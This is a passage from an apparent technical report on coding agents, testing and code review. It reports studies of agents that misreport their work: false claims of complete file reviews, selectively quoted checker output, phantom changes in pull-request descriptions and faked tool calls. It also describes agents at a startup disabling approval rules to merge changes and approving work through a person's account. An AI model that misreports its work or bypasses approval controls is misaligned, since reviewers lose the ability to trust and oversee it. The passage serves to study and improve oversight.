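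Mutation testing wouldn't reveal the larger error. The console has no code that adds up earlier reversals, so the tool has nothing to alter there. The third fee test could even raise the score, although it checks for the wrong behaviour. If the tool lowers the limit to 50 dollars, that test fails and kills the mutant. A high score means that the tests detect changes to the code's current behaviour, whether or not the bank wants that behaviour.

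Within that limit, the measure is useful. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) cites earlier research that found mutation scores to be a reasonable guide to how well tests detect real faults. But mutation testing takes computing time and human attention. If a test suite takes five minutes, running it on 200 mutants one after another takes nearly 17 hours, unless the tool can select only the relevant tests. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original code, so no test can detect them, and someone has to work out which undetected mutants matter.

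Measured by mutation score, agents can write tests about as well as people do. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports scores of 75% for Claude's tests, 65% for Cursor's and 55% for OpenAI Codex's, compared with 57% for human tests. The human tests killed more mutants per test, though, so a reviewer would get more out of reading each one.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that agents' own tests caught 68.1% of 1,962 mutants (small, deliberate code changes that tests should detect) planted in code that agents had changed for SWE-bench Verified. But only 5.2% of the mutants were caught by the agents' tests and missed by both the benchmark's hidden tests and the existing tests in the same files. The agents' tests would add more in everyday work, where no one has already written hidden tests for a new feature.

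Agents do much worse when they write tests from a spec. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), Sol's tests killed 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from detailed specifications. With the developers' documentation, which was often brief and incomplete, it wrote 40% fewer tests and killed only 4.0%. These scores aren't comparable with the other studies' scores, because those studies planted different faults, but the drop shows how much the tests depend on the spec. Even with the detailed specifications, Sol didn't test every requirement. To expose one mutant, a test had to give the program two input files. Claude Opus wrote such a test, but all of Sol's tests supplied a single file, much as the first two fee tests submit a single reversal.

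## The agent's own account of its work

Good tests help an engineer only if the agent ran them on the version of the code it handed over. If she didn't watch the work, she often has to rely on the agent's own report of whether it did this, which files it studied, and what it left undone.

### What a background agent hands back

Anything the agent writes to accompany a finished change is a claim. The accompanying output from other programs counts as evidence, provided the agent couldn't alter it.

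| Item | Who produces it | Claim or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completion message | The agent | Claim |
| Pull-request description | The agent | Claim |
| Ticked task list | Usually the agent | Claim |
| Test results quoted in a message | The agent, from a program's output | Claim, until someone finds the full output |
| Test log on the CI server | The server | Evidence of which tests passed on that version |
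| Diff | Version-control software | Evidence of what changed |
| Log of commands and their output | The harness | Evidence of what the agent ran and saw |
| Screenshot | A browser, on the agent's instructions | Evidence of one screen, which the agent chose |
| Reasoning trace | The model | Claim, though it may reveal a problem |

An agent can also misreport accurate evidence by quoting only part of it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker called Biome and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. Biome can print the same line even when it has found errors, but the agent reported "All clean". A later check found an error.

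A log isn't necessarily evidence either. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the orchestrator judged its own checks and also wrote the logs, one of which still listed a round of work as in progress when nothing was running. The workflow saved file inventories only for whole rounds, so nobody can repeat the checks that the orchestrator logged after each block of tasks.

### Claims to have read every file

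*Overclaiming* means reporting work or checks as done when the agent did them only partly or not at all. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured it with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, and turn a backlog of work into a plan. Each task had between 100 and 519 files and one to four planted defects. The prompt asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review.

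The researchers tested eight proprietary models in their makers' harnesses: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also ran four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

A program determined which files an agent had read by searching the agent's tool output for lines that occur in only one file. If any such line reached the agent or one of its subagents, the file counted as touched. A judging model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and decided whether the agent had admitted not reading them. This method doesn't require guessing what the agent intended.

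| Outcome | Share of all runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Didn't disclose the gap | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra accurately wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them.

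Skipping files can be sensible. In one release check, Opus 5 reported reading about 100 files in full and searching the others for particular problems, so a reader would know where the gaps were. The scoring was also lenient, because an agent that saw one line of every file could claim to have read them all without being marked as overclaiming.

The false claims often hid real omissions. Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. They missed even more, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted a gap, but readers of those reports knew the review was incomplete.

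In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. But the share of all reviews that were misleading matters more to a user, and by the same figures it fell from 46% to about 31%. The reviews that remained incomplete may have been different in kind, so the rise doesn't show that delegation made the agents less honest.

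More capable models weren't more candid about incomplete work. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, because a model learns to claim completion if graders reward a convincing report without checking the work behind it. They didn't test this explanation. OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims by its older o3 model and began rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, though nobody knows what the rate would have been without the new training.

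These percentages come from demanding tasks. The researchers used large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have put Claude models at a disadvantage. When they ran the judge eight times on each incomplete review, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases, though this doesn't show that the verdicts were correct. The tasks involved reading files rather than writing code, so in spec-driven work the results bear most directly on an agent's claim to have studied the repository before drafting a plan.

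### Reports from ordinary work

Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the logs of the preceding work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and two or more in 100. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the logs contradicted it or if it went beyond what the logs established, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs and who are probably not typical.

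The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after a developer challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Often it had done real work but drawn too broad a conclusion from it. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. Another reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version.

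A reviewer who saw the 225 passing tests would probably have believed the first report. Once developers noticed that something was wrong, they needed a median of three more messages to correct such a claim. In Tang and colleagues' larger collection of sessions, agents misreported their own work in 22.6% of the episodes in which developers objected to an agent's behaviour, and that share grew over time.

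Outright invention seems to be much rarer. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) includes 288 steps by Claude Code and Codex whose tool calls could be checked, and in every one the agent had run the tests before its final message. The study confirmed only 13 overclaims. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared final messages with command logs to count claims of passing tests that the agent had never run, destructive commands it hadn't mentioned, and edits it had barely described. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the other set-ups never did.

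These findings are consistent with Yang's much higher rate, because an agent can run every test and still conclude too much from the results. An admission of failure appears more reliable than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

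### Pull-request descriptions that don't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents in public repositories with more than 100 stars. They gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The first part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The second checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, appear in the diff. The third compares the description's wording with the type of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

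By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common type (45.4%) was a "phantom change", where the description includes a change that isn't in the code. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% were placeholders or incomplete.

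The true rate is probably higher than 1.7%. In a sample of 600 that two researchers labelled by hand, the score flagged only 55% of the serious mismatches, and 26% of its flags were false alarms. It also can't detect subtle errors. If the description of the online shop's download feature states that customers can export only their own orders, but the code doesn't check this, the file types and wording may still match.

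Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the flagged pull requests and had only eight of them merged. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so many of these may have been unfinished drafts that no project would have accepted. Without Copilot, the published figures give merge rates of 62% for flagged pull requests and about 82% for the others. The link between mismatch and rejection persisted after the researchers controlled for agent, task type and change size, but this doesn't show that the mismatch caused the rejection.

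Even a low rate matters to a reviewer who reads only the description. At 1.7%, a team that merges 200 agent-written pull requests a month would get three or four seriously wrong descriptions, with nothing in the text to identify them. The reviewers in the study could compare the description with the diff and reject the change, but someone who never opens the diff would presumably approve a phantom change as readily as a real one. Months of accurate descriptions would also give that reviewer less reason to check. A wrong description can mislead a review agent too.

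### What system cards report

AI companies publish a *system card* with a new model to describe how they tested it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

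That is a large improvement, but it doesn't carry over to every kind of report. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. In Anthropic's test, the failures appear in the session that the model has to summarise, whereas on OverclaimBench the model has to keep track of what it hasn't done, and an unopened file doesn't produce an error message.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. But Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in the same card that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". This matters for background tasks, where the agent that writes the final report may have done little of the work itself.

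Smyth and colleagues also report that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. That is a different kind of evidence from Anthropic's summary test, so we can't tell from the cards which company's models report more honestly. OverclaimBench allows a more direct comparison, but only for file reviews.

### Reasoning traces

Some agents also return a reasoning trace, the text the model generated while working out what to do. The trace can help reviewers find problems. For example, if it includes doubts about a fix and the final message doesn't mention them, the reviewer knows to check that fix.

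A trace that expresses no doubts is much weaker evidence that the work is sound. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' written reasoning left out what had led to their answers. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says in its September 2026 safety overview that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, is substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6. A trace can also be longer than the diff, in which case a reviewer with time to read the trace could read the code instead.

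### Making a report checkable

Yang and colleagues propose that each important claim should come with the version it refers to, the conditions of the check, the supporting record, and anything still unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a mock in place of the real program and then told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. A better report would have given the mock test's result and said that nobody had tried the plugin in the real program.

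Linking claims to logs lets a reviewer look up the evidence, but she still has to judge whether it supports the claim. The log must also be one that the agent can't write to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

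An independent process, such as the CI server, can rerun the commands on the final version. This exposes a false claim that the tests pass, and it covers edits the agent made after its last test run. But rerunning a weak test doesn't make it stronger. As *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out, a rerun also can't establish what the agent itself verified. If the agent claims to have tried the download with 10,000 orders, rerunning the ordinary tests won't confirm that. Some actions, such as deleting customer records, aren't safe to repeat.

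A file inventory, made by a program before and after the work, shows which files the agent added, changed or removed. Unlike a normal diff, it can include files that version control ignores. It can't show whether a change was right. Abdo and Brom's inventory check also missed an edit they had made to a chapter themselves, because a running task had declared that file.

The agent can also tie each acceptance criterion to its evidence. For the online shop, the result might look like this:

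| Acceptance criterion | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The file has one row per order | CI test on the final version | Passed |
| Customers can download only their own orders | None | Not checked |
| The file opens in a spreadsheet program | Screenshot from an earlier version | Check again |

A reviewer can see from the second row that the check is missing without reading the code. But that row exists only because the criterion is in the spec. A program should also fill in the evidence column, since an agent can link a claim to a test that has little to do with it.

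A second model can compare the claims with the logs before a person reads the report. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this, using GPT-6 Astra. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. These figures are measured against the researchers' own labels, so they don't reveal any errors that the labels and the detector share. Because the detector examines claims, it may miss a gap that the agent never mentions. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

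A complete log can confirm that an agent opened a file, but it can't show that the agent understood what it read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked the model to approve it. In the runs where it did, the model often described the faulty step as if it were correct and claimed to have checked the argument line by line.

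## Human code review when agents write most of the code

An engineer who doubts an agent's report can still read the diff, but she may not have time if many other diffs are waiting.

### One company's reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures. (This He is not the one who ran the experiment on plans.) The researchers studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The researchers obtained the company's tool logs and the history of 196,212 pull requests, covering 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

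The company's average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Reviewers face the full increase, but AI caused only part of it. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI itself multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46.

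The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
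| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages don't show how much the volume grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had about 310. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to roughly 65, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to roughly 99.

After the mandate, the median reviewer gave twice as many silent approvals but still commented on about three pull requests a month. That looks more like clearing a queue than reading twice as much code with the same care. A silent approval is not proof of a careless review, however, because a reviewer can read the code carefully and find nothing to discuss, and half of the pull requests already got a silent approval before the mandate.

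He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin. The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. They warn that these measures miss many defects. For example, if the online shop's download feature doesn't check who owns an order, nobody will undo the change until someone notices the missing check.

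The changes that people did review moved slowly. An AI-written pull request took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size in the same month. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes went through human review.

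### Fourteen minutes per change

Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a week to read changes. If ten arrive, she can spend 30 minutes on each, but if 21 arrive, she has about 14 minutes for each. The changes may also get longer, as they did at the company, where the median grew from 35 lines to 61. If each of her changes grew by that much, her time per line would fall from 51 seconds to 14.

She would need 10.5 hours a week to keep spending 30 minutes on each of the 21 changes. Otherwise she can read them all quickly, or read 10 properly and leave the other 11 to automated checks. The company seems to have done some of both.

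Reviewing is one of several human steps between writing code and releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and background agents, they estimated these combined effects:

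| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, a low value that means one can't easily replace the other. In their model, even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases only by a limited amount unless the human steps also got faster.

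Review can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the steepest fall is between lines and commits, before anyone else reviews the code. The researchers inferred the bottlenecks from the totals and didn't time any reviewers. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little. In four app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but their total use didn't rise.

### Signs of the same pressure elsewhere

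Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on data from 22,000 developers whose employers use the company's measurement software. Faros has a commercial interest in showing that engineering teams need measuring. It reports that median review time grew fivefold and that 31% more pull requests merged without any review. Osmani explains in *Agentic Code Review* that these figures describe teams moving from low to high use of AI. The 31% is an increase, not the share of pull requests that had no review. If it counts pull requests, the unreviewed share could even have fallen. For example, a team that went from 10 unreviewed pull requests out of 100 to 13 out of 150 would show a 30% increase, while its unreviewed share fell from 10% to under 9%.

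Many AI-assisted changes to open-source projects have no visible reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests by agents in popular repositories. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. A maintainer can read a change without recording a review or comment, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of changes that went unread. Some of these projects may also have only one active developer.

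It isn't clear that people review AI-written code less because AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review than those without, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap. One explanation is that a few very productive contributors account for most of the unreviewed AI code. In that case, a team could learn more by studying how those people work than by setting one review rate for all AI-written changes.

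### Why reading fails under load

A large change takes longer to read and is harder to follow. A reviewer can keep a 35-line change to one file in her head. If the change touches eight files, she also has to check that they still work together, and the agent may have missed a ninth file that it should have changed.

AI-written code also gives a hurried reader few clues about where to look. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* calls it "superficially convincing", with good names and a consistent style that hide faults in the logic. This is a vendor's opinion, but the problem is plausible. When people wrote the code, a confusing name or a clumsy workaround could show where the author had struggled. An agent can write an equally tidy download function with or without the ownership check, so developers who rely on skimming for something that looks wrong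 won't notice when the check is missing.

The reviewer may also have nobody who can explain the code. The engineer who opened the pull request may not know why the agent's code caches answers for ten minutes rather than one. She can ask the agent, but it may give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice.

Finally, a reviewer who has approved many good changes tends to check the next one less carefully, which researchers call *automation complacency*. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and takes away the practice they need to step in. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for a senior engineer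 with 20 other pull requests waiting. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't cure it.

It is partly reasonable to read a reliable agent's code less closely, because it has fewer faults. This becomes a problem when the reviewer's care falls faster than the agent's error rate. Suppose ten of every 100 changes have a serious fault and the reviewer catches 60% of them, so four get through. If better agents halve the number of faults to five but she now catches only 20%, four still get through. If the agents also produce twice as many changes, users get twice as many faults as before. Complacency would matter less if the agents improved much more. If only one change in 200 were faulty, fewer faults would get through than before, even if she caught none.

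The catch rates in this example are invented. The studies of review activity can't provide real ones because they record who reviewed a change and whether they commented, but not which faults they missed. To measure catch rates, researchers would have to plant known faults in agent-written changes and vary how many changes each person reviews. Anthropic ran a similar test with permission prompts, and people blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on. That result may not apply to code review, because a prompt shows a single command, while a diff can take half an hour to understand. Giving reviewers a machine-written review may not stop them from missing serious faults. In an experiment cited by *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), it helped experts find additional minor faults but no additional serious ones.

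### What people learn when AI writes the code

Reviewers need to understand code well enough to see what is wrong with it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using AI makes this skill harder to learn. They asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Some could use an AI assistant, the others wrote the code by hand, and everyone then took a quiz.

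The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers work. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. An engineer who delegates from a spec works more like the second group. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap in scores may partly reflect existing differences between the people in the two groups.

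The experiment measured what people had learned about a new library after less than half an hour's work, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers forget how to review familiar code. In other controlled experiments, people similarly performed better while they had AI help but showed no gain or a loss when they worked without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises these experiments and reports that the result depends heavily on how people interact with the AI, and that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

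*Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (Tanaka, Igaki and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 students in a course at Osaka Institute of Technology. The students worked in four teams and built web applications by having agents investigate, plan, implement and review. Nearly every week, instructors asked each student to explain the code they had committed and rated their understanding from 0 to 3.

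Students who wrote code without AI consistently understood it well. In the ninth week, AI use rose sharply in three of the four teams and their understanding fell. Their understanding improved again the next week, after the instructors talked to them, even in one team where AI use stayed high.

According to the paper's abstract, using agents tended to encourage students to continue without fully understanding the code, but the data support this only weakly. Across all the students, the link between AI use and understanding wasn't statistically significant, and stronger students may have needed less help. The weekly interviews may have weakened any link, because knowing they would have to explain their code gave students a reason to study it.

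A company could copy the interviews by asking an engineer to explain one agent-written change a week. This would take perhaps 15 minutes and would reveal gaps in her understanding that clicking an approval button doesn't. It would cover only a small share of the code, but she wouldn't know in advance which change she'd have to explain.

Engineers can understand the system through its specs, as some advocates of spec-driven work would argue, but only if they write or study those specs. In six of the spec-driven student projects examined in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), agents committed every spec. One student's entire instruction was "you can write the spec". Across all the projects, 14% of the specs first appeared in the same commit as the code they described, so those specs may not have guided the code at all. Students with a deadline may take more shortcuts than professionals, but the practitioners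 interviewed about spec-driven work often had agents draft their specs too.

### What an approval certifies

A team that requires approval for every change may still not know whether a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, where Manji is the technical lead of a three-person engineering team. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which outsiders examine how it protects clients' data. To show that it controlled changes to its main code, it required someone other than the author to approve each one before it was merged.

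GitHub enforces such a rule by comparing accounts. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through his own account. One session reviewed the other engineers' pull requests, checked that the tests had passed, and submitted approvals in his name.

From 3 to 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main code, not counting routine updates by bots. All of them met the rule, but for 71 (27%) the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Of those 71, 57 were also marked as agent work. In the record, these 57 appear as one colleague approving another's work, although an agent had helped write the change and another agent had submitted the approval.

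Manji made some of the decisions about those 71 changes himself and had the agent pass them on, and he left others to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell who made each decision.

The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, mostly for changes that Manji's agents had opened. One engineer told him, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." This engineer has review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft a review, then checks their findings and decides. The engineer may therefore miss problems that the agents missed.

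GitHub's record of an approval also leaves out any conditions the reviewer attached. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants to enforce a condition has to withhold approval until someone meets it.

An agent with an administrator's account can also switch off the rule that requires approval before a merge. Before October, agents at Bashi AI repeatedly did this to merge a change and then switched the rule back on. In one case, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request, and restored the rule ten seconds later. Some of this happened under a recorded emergency procedure, but it shows that the rule offered little protection against anyone using that account.

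Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting approvals only from a list of people. Agents could still comment and merge, but only people could change the rules. His team hasn't tried this yet. If agents couldn't use people's accounts, this would show that a person approved the change, but not what that person had read, so he also advises teams to state what an approval means. At Bashi AI, he says, an engineer's approval means the engineer checked the agents' findings and accepted the change.

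The case comes from one very small company. Manji wrote about his own practices and manages the two engineers he surveyed. Other teams whose agents use people's accounts could easily have the same gap in their records without knowing it.

Most developers believe that people must answer for an agent's mistakes. An engineer can take responsibility for a change without reading it, much as a manager does for her staff's work. Colleagues then know from her approval whom to call when something breaks. The approval adds no evidence that the change works, and a colleague who assumes from it that she read the code will be misled.

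### Reading every change

The strongest reason to read every change is that nobody knows beforehand which ones contain errors visible only in the code. A team that reads only risky-looking changes depends on someone recognising the risk, and the online shop's download feature, for example, might look like a minor convenience. Regular reading also keeps people familiar with the system, and they will need that familiarity when it fails in a way the agent can't fix.

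However, much human code review was already shallow before agents wrote most of the code. Few review comments at Microsoft in 2013 concerned defects, and reviewers at the company with the productivity mandate were already approving about half of pull requests without comment. Manji cites Monperrus's argument that inspection by agents will supersede human code review, and a report from Anthropic that its engineers review the intent of a change rather than every line. A team loses little by dropping human review if a reviewer with 14 minutes only confirms what the tests have already shown.

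This is a good argument against shallow reading, but it doesn't show that careful reading is useless. Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. When one engineer ran a test on an agent-written change five times, it failed three times, although it had passed on the server. Reading only the diff, or approving it again after a routine update, added little. Two people's opinions are thin evidence, but they suggest reviewers could do more good by running the program than by glancing at every line.

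The reviewer with 300 minutes could spend 30 minutes on each of seven changes and about six minutes on each of the other 14. In the online shop, she might choose the seven from changes that affect payments, permissions or stored customer data. She could choose one of the seven at random instead, because a list of risky changes will leave out risks that nobody thought of. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may merge without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer review.

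## Agents that review other agents' code

A reviewer who has time to read only seven of 21 changes properly has to leave the other 14 to automated checks. One such check is a review agent, which inspects a change and reports defects. At the company with the productivity mandate, most pull requests eventually got an automated AI review. The value of those reviews depends on which bugs the agents find and whether they miss the same bugs that the coding agent missed.

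### From a diff to a list of comments

A review agent works much like a coding agent but writes comments instead of code. In the tests described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the agent receives the repository as it was before the change, the project's history, the diff, and the title and description of the pull request. Nobody tells it whether the change contains a bug. It usually starts with the diff and the history, then reads and searches other files.

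Suppose the agent is reviewing the online shop's download feature. The diff contains a new function that takes an order number and returns a file. If the agent searches for other functions that load orders, it may find that each first checks who owns the order. It can then report that the new function lacks this check. The agent doesn't need a test to find the problem, but it does have to decide to search.

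The agent then ranks its findings by severity, because developers won't read a long list to the end. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a security review tool that adds a step before the ranking, in which the model explains each issue again and drops those that no longer seem reasonable. This should remove some false alarms, although the model could also drop a real problem.

The findings then go to a person, who decides what to fix, or straight back to the coding agent. Some set-ups let the reviewer change the code itself, which is faster, but the reviewer may break working code.

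A review can also fail without anyone noticing. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a system in which one company's agent comments on the finished work of another's. When Xu and Chen deliberately cut off the reviewer's input, an early version of the system recorded a completed review even if only 1% of the text had arrived, as long as the reviewer replied that it had found no problems. A later version still accepted a verdict from a reviewer program that had ended with an error. They fixed both faults, but they had tested only their own software, so it isn't known how common such faults are elsewhere. Still, a report of no problems means little unless the harness has confirmed that the reviewer received the whole change.

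In their pilot, reviews of eight out of 20 answers about a codebase produced at least one finding that a judging model rated important. The other 12 reviews cost money but produced no such findings.

### How many known bugs the agents find

Older benchmarks mostly checked whether an agent's comments resembled those of human reviewers, who miss bugs and raise trivial points. *Lights-off* introduces CRBugBench, which instead uses bugs that people confirmed and fixed. It has 1,800 tasks: 1,000 from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two very large repositories at one company.

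In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge. In the other half, someone reported it afterwards, and the researchers traced the fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and considered 37 valid. An agent succeeds on a task if a panel of three models judges that one of its first five comments identifies the known bug.

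These are the results of the best model from February 2026 and the best from July on the open-source tasks, in percent:

| Known bugs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by people before the merge | 59.1 | 79.6 |
| Found after the merge | 36.4 | 64.2 |
| Both groups | 47.7 | 71.9 |

The share of missed bugs nearly halved in five months. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, found 78% as many bugs for about a fifth of the cost.

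The second row matters most to a team that keeps its human reviewers, because the agent found nearly two thirds of the bugs that people had missed. Replacing the reviewers carries a risk, since the best agent in the first row missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught.

CRBugBench measures how many bugs agents find but not how many false alarms they raise. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and each task has only one known bug. The other comments may be real problems, matters of taste or mistakes. Every task contains a bug, whereas many changes in daily work don't, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent that always reports a problem. A reviewer who receives 21 changes a week would get about 126 comments. If she has 300 minutes and spends them all on the comments, she has less than two and a half minutes for each and no time left to look for anything the agent missed.

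### Where the agents fail

The agents did worse on the company's code than on the open-source code, by up to 25.5%, partly because the company's bugs are harder to see. In the open-source tasks, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the diff alone, compared with 22.8% in the company's. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, of the project or of how the program behaves when it runs. But this difference explained only about a fifth of the gap in performance. The models' training data may also have included some of the open-source projects, perhaps with the bug fixes, but it can't have included the company's code.

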